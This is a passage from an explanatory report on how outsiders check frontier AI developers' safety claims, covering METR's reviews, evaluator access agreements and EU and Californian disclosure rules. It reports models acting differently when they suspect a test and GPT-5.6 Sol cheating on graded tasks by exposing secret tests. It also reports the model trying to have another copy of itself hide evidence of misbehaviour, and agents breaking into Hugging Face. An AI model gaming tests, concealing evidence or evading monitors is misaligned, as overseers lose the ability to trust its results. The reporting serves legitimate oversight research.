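If suspicion caused DeepSeek's whole gap and the model suspected a test in, say, a quarter of episodes, the measured rate would be about 35 per cent, four points lower than without suspicion. But some tasks may be more obviously artificial and also easier to refuse, which would produce a gap even if suspicion had no effect. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the right response might be to refuse, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid. The researchers could say much less about closed models, because the GPT models rarely returned their reasoning and Claude's summaries never mentioned a test.

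With a fully open model such as OLMo 3, outsiders can look for the cause. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj measured how often the model remarked on tests at successive stages of training. These remarks became much more common between the pretrained model and step 1,000 of training on example answers. When a reader asked whether a change of grader had caused the jump, Bharadwaj replied that the grader had stayed the same. OLMo 3 and its successor, OLMo 3.1, share the same training data and differ only in how long the last stage ran, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the extra training. Nobody outside Anthropic can make that comparison for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. However, OLMo is a much weaker model than either, so its results may not carry over to them.

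### Permission to test

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards or produce harmful material, but a safety test may have to do both. The developer can respond by closing the tester's account in the middle of a study or taking legal action. Researchers who fear losing access may avoid the most sensitive tests or withhold their findings, so a lack of published failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

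Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from closure. The most important condition was that companies should not have sole discretion over who counts as acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Otherwise a company could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

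In 2025, Longpre and other researchers also called for coordinated reporting of flaws. They asked for a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and a shared channel to pass each report to every developer it concerns. Software companies have long had similar arrangements for security holes. AI developers need the shared channel because a weakness in one company's model often exists in others.

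Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat their safeguards against biological misuse. The companies chose who could take part, and OpenAI required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such programmes help a developer repair its safeguards, but readers of its technical report can learn little about how well those safeguards work unless the developer also publishes how many people tried to defeat them, for how long, and how many succeeded.

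## Reviews by outsiders who are given private access

Developers give a few organisations access that customers don't have: to a model before its release, a version without its filters, its unedited reasoning, internal test results, and sometimes the staff who did the work. This access can settle questions that public testing leaves open. But the reviewers usually sign confidentiality agreements, so readers get their conclusions with only part of the evidence.

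Many of the best-documented reviews come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Alibaba models that METR could download without anyone's permission.

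### What each level of access lets a reviewer check

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to fill the gap. They treated access to the model, information about it and time to work as separate things, and proposed three levels:

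| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internals, such as log probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

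Even black-box access can be more useful than an ordinary API account. The developer may switch off the filters or supply a version that doesn't refuse. Access to the model's reasoning helps reviewers tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability. Reviewers can also start before release, when a bad result could still change the decision to release the model.

Log probabilities make rare failures easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer with a probability of 0.001. A reviewer who can only ask questions will see it about once in 1,000 tries, and the standard error of the measured rate, √(0.001 × 0.999 / 1,000), is about as large as the rate itself. A reviewer with log probabilities can get 0.001 directly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but only for answers the reviewer has thought of.

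With white-box access, the reviewer can search for failures more systematically. Gradients show how small changes to the input would alter the output, so the reviewer can calculate, rather than guess, which changes push the model towards a harmful answer. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the model has learned not to show. With access to activations, the reviewer can run experiments like Anthropic's on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

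Stephen Casper, one of Charnock's co-authors, and other colleagues had argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues cite that work for the claims that deeper access can reveal hidden weaknesses and dangerous abilities, and that evaluators with little technical information struggle to assess the properties a developer reports. Clean results put only loose bounds on failure rates, which also supports the case for deeper access. But white-box methods can also fail, as Donnelly and colleagues found when they tried to detect evaluation awareness from a model's activations.

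Reviewers can be short of time as well as access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest period on Charnock and colleagues' scale is more than 20 working days, which gives reviewers time to design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that go wrong and run them again.

Developers have reason to hesitate, because a reviewer with log probabilities could work out a model's width, as Carlini and colleagues did, and someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and audit trails. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers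 directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR black-box API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, with the model's raw reasoning included. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

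METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts:

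| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

Excluding the cheating attempts seems fairest, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. But METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that most strongly determine the curve. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

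METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so the conclusion depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

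The access gave METR evidence about the model's behaviour that a customer could not have collected, though it did not produce a precise number. METR saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, arguing that if OpenAI's methods caught these fairly overt faults, they would probably also catch more worrying ones. However, a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them better. METR wrote that outsiders cannot rule this out by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

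OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR said both sides understood informally that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR had said much the same about its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material removed from the GPT-5 evaluation: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report.

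But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Since METR's conclusion was favourable to OpenAI, the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have blocked an unfavourable one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed developers' arguments about their own models, including those in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This conclusion relied on claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted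 across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR accepted the report's claim about complex tasks and mostly accepted its other two claims. Its main objection was that hiding a bad motive may not be a complex task. Training might teach a model to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning, just as a person can keep quiet about something without planning to. METR thought this was unlikely to be dangerous in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

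Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples of test data and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. If it had, the absence of such writing would be much weaker evidence of good intentions.

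The best evidence for the value of private access comes from a follow-up question METR asked Anthropic. Anthropic had first told METR that training put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later described the issue publicly in the Haiku 4.5 system card. No customer could have discovered this through an API. Anthropic apparently hadn't known it either, so even an honest developer can give reviewers a wrong answer and correct it only when they ask for details.

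METR could do little to check some of Anthropic's answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic agreed and let METR contact volunteers privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not verify Anthropic's training compute figures at all.

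During the review, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant ones to nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, and METR had added some new objections. Readers of the final document cannot see what METR thought of the original report. METR changed its practice in 2026. For each of its next two reviews, it published one version about the report it first received and another about the revised text, and it recommended the first to readers.

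In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it had more reservations this time. It thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, which would weaken their results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also wrote that it was more confident because customers had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

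METR's third review was the most critical. In May 2026, METR examined a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about use of the model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the response options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

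METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR considered Anthropic's planned changes to the section but still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

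In both 2026 reviews, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. That is sound evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. The May review was also useful only briefly, because it covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR treated that model as outside the review's scope.

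### How METR judges redactions

Companies often remove passages from a risk report before publishing it. Readers can see that something is missing, at best, but not whether it matters. For the October 2025 review, Anthropic let METR compare the full text with the public one and asked it to comment on four points:

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much did Anthropic remove, and about what? | Relatively little, about data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research |
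| Justification | Do the stated reasons fit the missing passages? | Yes, they concerned misuse or commercial secrets |
| Balance | Does the developer's interest outweigh the public's? | Yes, disclosure would have brought little benefit or some harm |
| Materiality | Do the missing passages affect the reviewer's assessment? | Yes, in the comparisons between models |

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It similarly states at the top that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

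Materiality is the most useful of the four criteria to an outsider, because readers cannot check an argument that depends on withheld information, even if the company has an excellent reason to withhold it. In the October 2025 review, the material passages concerned effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods. Tripling compute and doubling efficiency, for example, raises effective compute sixfold. Anthropic used its estimate of the increase in effective compute to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the previous model.

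METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate but asked it to summarise what was missing. The published report then disclosed that Anthropic had shared the estimate with METR. METR had not been able to verify it, so even readers who trust METR completely have to rely on Anthropic for the estimate.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

Until recently, METR described its work with developers as informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that companies had given METR some non-public access, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments about access. Pressure for such commitments grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In September, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

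Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to a Reuters report on CNA, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what they cover. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

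METR is in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

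Even METR still has no access to the model's architecture, customer data or legally privileged documents. METR's list of assumptions from 2025 suggests that the architecture matters to safety. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm that the model does not perform especially large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next. If it did, important parts of its reasoning might never appear in writing. Someone who knew the architecture could check this directly, but METR will probably have to rely on indirect evidence or Anthropic's word.

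OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the terms of these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Reviewer and developer | Question | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of the company's risk assessors | No architecture, customer data or privileged documents |
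| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records, for four months | OpenAI may redact and chooses which staff Apollo meets |
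| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and documents, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo plans to send six people and publish two reports. Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo may publish a claim made in an interview only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that OpenAI had skipped a safety test, Apollo might confirm this from the test records. If OpenAI declines to attest to a claim, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

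Critics said these terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that their pilots are short, they have no access to the company's Slack messages and their contact with staff is limited. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, which disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

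OpenAI explained its terms by saying that each assessor gets what its evaluation needs and that the procedures are meant to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessment. The company also noted that the field has no standard terms yet and called the agreements a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the work as support for its commitments under the White House accord of September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

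Matching access to the task is reasonable when the task is narrow. Transluce doesn't need everyone's messages to find gaps in a set of tests. OpenAI's written terms may even be more generous in one respect, since they include source code, while Anthropic withholds the architecture. But an assessor with an agreed list of documents is unlikely to find a problem that nobody anticipated when drawing up the list. Being able to find such problems is the main advantage of working like an employee, which is the access Altman had promised.

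A dispute over dismissals made the limits on staff contact look worse. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe Balesni and Korbak may be reluctant to speak frankly to an assessor.

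The number of reviewers matters too. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, but he would still rather have the six than no reviewers at all.

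NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and limitations of the work. METR's list of updates includes reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing labelled as a report by the embedded team. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027.

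### Does a chosen reviewer satisfy universalism?

Private reviews partly meet Merton's requirement that anyone can apply the same criteria to a claim. METR published its list of assumptions and its criteria for redactions, so another reviewer could put the same questions to another developer, as METR has done with OpenAI. But readers can't see the answers, and reviewers can't see the private information unless the developer invites them.

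A developer can bias a review through its choice of reviewer, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five equally competent reviewers would give the same risk slightly different ratings, scattered at random around the truth. If the developer invites the most lenient, the published rating will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too favourable. The same selection effect occurred with Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose METR for leniency, and it gave METR its deepest access five months after METR had found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate.

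Reviewers may also hesitate to offend a company whose cooperation they need. METR reduces this pressure by accepting no payment for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it receives free use of models, and it could not do most of this work if developers stopped inviting it. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned the offer down.

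The new publication rights answer part of the objection. Without a veto over findings, a developer can't suppress a bad result, which OpenAI legally could have done with parts of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Rules that let reviewers disclose redactions and refusals also help, because readers learn where evidence is missing. But these rights cover only what the reviewer found, so they don't help if the developer set too narrow a question or withheld the relevant records.

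Using several reviewers reduces the dependence on any one organisation's judgement. If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw, there is a 9 per cent chance that two reviewers will both miss it. But if there is also a 20 per cent chance that the developer has not shown them the relevant records, the probability rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.09, or about 27 per cent. Adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 20 per cent. OpenAI's four assessors don't provide even this much protection because each has a different question, and at least two would have to examine the same claim with the same evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that someone else can repeat the work.

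The same organisation can also have very different access at different companies. METR can study incidents and practices across Anthropic, while its assignment at OpenAI concerns a single training run. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic, that may be because it could look in more places. Comparing the two results like benchmark scores would therefore penalise the developer that gave more access.

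To make such differences visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit can justify. Charnock and colleagues' levels instead describe the auditor's access. At AAL-1, the best current practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on the company's statements and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they depend less on those statements, see more non-public information and look at the organisation as a whole. They could rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

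METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than its earlier reviews were, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots give assessors more than an API, but each covers a small part of the organisation. Neither arrangement could rule out deception by a determined developer. Readers would at least know this if the level were published and someone other than the developer had assigned it.

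Brundage and colleagues also want rules for the auditors themselves: standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under review. A separate non-profit body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation. In autumn 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own reviewers and negotiated separate terms with them. Under the proposal, the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, but the public would usually see only a summary or a redacted version. Readers would therefore still have to trust the auditor, although the developer would not have written the auditor's terms. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work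 from such a system but would also have to obey its rules.

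## Disclosure to regulators in confidence or to the public

METR can read Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic invited it to. Several laws now entitle officials to information about a model even if the developer objects, and some also entitle the public to part of that information. Officials can generally get exact figures, while the public gets a summary.

### Who sees what under the EU's AI Act

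The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. They apply to general-purpose models, roughly what the transparency index calls foundation models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3 would have qualified in 2020. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "systemic risk", and its provider must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. The Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk.

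*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) divides the Act's disclosure duties into three tiers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the technical documentation described in Annex XI. Firms that build on a model receive the shorter set of information in Annex XII. The public gets a summary of the training data.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. It comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which shows who may see each item. The table combines the form with the rules on public summaries and safety reports.

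| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days by type of chip | Range in months | Nothing | Nothing |
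| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing | Range for each type of data |
| Sources of data | Categories, and how the developer obtained and selected the data | The same | Categories | Main datasets and a description of the rest |
| Training method and reasons for it | About 600 words | The same | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | The same | Nothing | Nothing |
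| Safety assessment (systemic risk only) | Full report before release | Not covered by the form | Not covered by the form | Summary "as necessary" |

"Nothing" means that these rules do not require disclosure. A developer may always publish more, and the Code encourages it to consider doing so.

Firms that build on a model learn little about its architecture or size. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, *Annex XII*, lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the things they must receive. The form gives them only a range for the parameters, and the highest range is "more than one trillion". If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is right, a firm using it would learn only that it has more than one trillion parameters. For the architecture, the form recommends a 20-word description and offers "a transformer architecture" as an example, a detail OpenAI made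 public about GPT-4 in 2023.

The AI Office's exact figures are useful because officials can test them against one another. The form's printed examples, which are only illustrations and don't describe a single model, show how. They include 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters, 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens and a training compute of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, the first two give

6 × 7.3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

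which is a little over a quarter of the stated compute. If a real developer reported these numbers, the AI Office would have reason to ask whether it had trained on the data nearly four times over. The form's sample hardware, 400,000 days of A100 time and 200,000 days of H100 time, could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. The chips would then have run at 86 per cent of their peak, when 30 to 50 per cent is typical, so officials could question that as well.

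A national authority would not notice the first discrepancy. It would see a model with 50 to 100 billion parameters, 2 × 10¹³ training tokens and about 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Allowing for rounding, the parameter and token counts imply between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the three figures would appear to agree.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code, the AI Office gets only the documentation it requests. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's work at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act obliges everyone who receives the documents to keep trade secrets and other business information confidential. The developer must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after it puts the model on the market,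 so an investigator could later see what the company had recorded at release.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code commits developers of models with systemic risk to sending the AI Office a safety assessment before release, without waiting for a request. This Model Report covers the risks the developer identified, how it assessed them and what it did about them. Developers also commit to publishing summarised versions "as necessary". For a European release, the fullest argument that a model is safe may therefore be in a document that readers of the technical report never see.

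The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* objects that signatories need not share any model documentation with the public. The Act requires every provider of a closed general-purpose model to publish only one item about how it made the model, a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act's aim that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The provider names its main datasets, describes other sources and gives the size of each type of data as a range. For text from the web, the template asks larger companies for the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. This list might show that the developer collected text from a site that hosts a benchmark, but it would not show whether the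 test questions were still in the data after filtering.

### What American law requires

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies did not have to make any of this information public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

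California's SB 53 has since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold. By the usual estimates, GPT-4 is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but well below California's, while Grok-3 is above both.

| | Public | Officials | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order of 2023 (revoked) | Nothing | Training plans, security of the weights, results of red-team tests | Not applicable |
| SB 53, California, since January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Summaries of the risks of internal use every three months; reports of serious incidents | From published documents, trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
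| AB 2013, California, since January 2026 | Summary of training data on twelve topics | Nothing further | No exception for trade secrets |

SB 53 requires the report on a new model to describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers must report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

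By law, a developer that redacts a published document must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements resemble two of the four questions METR asked about Anthropic's redactions. But the law does not require anyone to say, as METR did, whether the missing passage affects the conclusion.

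SB 53 also does not require developers to disclose any item that OpenAI withheld in 2023. A reader who knows that the law applies can infer at most that the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Officials will receive more information about models that the public cannot use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 and the EU's Code both cover a developer's internal use of its models, but that neither specifies what information about this use the developer should disclose or publish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to report safety incidents to officials within 72 hours.

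The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and gives neither officials nor readers a legal right to see anything.

AB 2013 is the only one of these American measures that deals with training data. According to a federal court's description, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers of generative AI that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it. The law has no compute threshold, so it covers small models too.

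### Whether developers have complied

The EU's duty to publish a training-data summary took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027, but the leading companies have all released newer ones. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) found no summary from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the EU's template requires.

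Blankvoort and colleagues graded five summaries of training data, mostly from open-source developers, and all passed except Microsoft's for its Phi model. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, got top marks throughout. Since smaller teams have written adequate summaries, it is hard to argue that the task is too burdensome for OpenAI or Google, though a developer that has already published its data has nothing left to hide and probably faces less risk of a lawsuit.

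The summaries may also have been missing because the Commission had no power to enforce the rules until August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues presume that the companies were exploiting this gap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. The Act allows it to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

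A developer can give the Commission all the technical documentation it requests for a model without readers of the developer's technical report learning anything. But anyone can look for the training-data summary on the company's website, so outsiders can check whether the company has met that duty. They depend on the Commission to check the others.

Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. The Act still applies to both companies, and they have to show in some other way that they meet the obligations covered by the parts they did not sign.

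xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company argued that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and "gut the AI industry".

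On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he refused because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He decided only whether the law should stay in force for the time being, so AI Law Wiki goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling to uphold a state law on AI transparency.

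xAI appealed. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its brief of May 2026 as calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom". Bonta replied in July that the law concerns only commercial speech, which American states have more freedom to regulate. As MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports, he argued that facts about training data help consumers choose between models. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state on broader grounds. The institute, which defends free speech, argued in a brief of 22 July that large companies control information about systems that are becoming part of public life, and that the public needs it to make decisions as citizens as well as consumers.

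CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by a research group on AI policy, predicted that the appeal court would rule later in 2026 and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with AB 2013. If so, two of xAI's closest competitors think it is possible to obey the law, although they may read "high-level summary" to require very little.

### The case for secrecy

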